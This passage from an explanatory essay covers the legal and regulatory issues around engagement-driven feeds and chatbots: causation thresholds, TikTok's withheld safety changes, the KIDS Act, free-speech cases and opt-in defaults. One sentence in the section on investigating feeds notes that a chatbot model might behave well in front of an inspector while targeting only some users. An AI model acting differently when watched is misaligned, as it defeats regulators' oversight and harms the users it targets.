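Here R is 1.5, so the share is one third. A civil claimant usually has to show that the feature more likely than not caused their depression, and on these figures alone it probably did not cause any given user's. The share exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. With a smaller increase, claimants also need evidence about themselves, such as when their symptoms began and what they were watching at the time. For a regulator, the same made-up figures mean 50,000 extra cases of depression per million heavy users, which would be a very strong reason to act.

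Companies sometimes have the data needed to determine how a design change affects users on average. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that an internal TikTok review found the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the group with other users could show whether the changes helped people on average, but not whether they would have saved him. The case also raises an ethical problem for the experiments researchers want companies to run, because withholding a protection from some users is much harder to defend than withholding a suspect feature.

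Regulators may not need access to the training objective to investigate a feed. A Commission official said that the TikTok investigation "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", because investigators could watch what the feed did. Chatbots are harder to investigate this way, because a model that targets only a few users may behave well in front of an inspector. A regulator would then want to see what the company rewarded in training and how it chose between versions.

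A ban on an objective can also be easy to comply with while changing very little. The proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Under a literal reading, a ranking formula that gave 99 per cent of its weight to engagement and 1 per cent to a survey would comply. The rule's effect would depend on how much weight regulators required platforms to give to signals other than engagement.

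### Free speech and consumer choice

Companies in the United States can object to regulation on the grounds that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a platform's decisions about which posts to include and how to order them as expressive. But it expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the platform's own standards. A company that defends its feed by saying it merely gives people what they click on may therefore weaken its claim that the feed is speech.

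The law on chatbots is even less settled. The mother of a boy who had died by suicide brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a final ruling on that question.

The objection is strongest when a regulator's concern depends on what the content is about. The Commission says its rabbit-hole case is not about removing videos, but it singled out sadness, isolation and body image. A widow might watch many videos about grief because they comfort her, and a feed designed to break up the sequence would override her judgment about how many to watch. Rules on autoplay or on how a chatbot replies to a goodbye avoid much of this problem because they apply whatever the subject is.

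Others object that adults should be free to use products they like, even compulsive ones. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, gave this reason for not extending the KIDS Act's ban on addictive features to adults. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), she acknowledges that such features can harm adults too but points out that many adults like them, for example streaks that help them exercise or learn a language.

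That is a good argument against a ban, but it does not settle what the default should be. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in, though people who answer such consultations are not typical consumers.

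Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that people will treat the switches like cookie banners, which they click away without reading. Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests that few people will look for a switch. If the features were off by default, the Spanish learner could still keep her streak by turning it on with one tap. Companies would lose the users who never wanted the features enough to turn them on.
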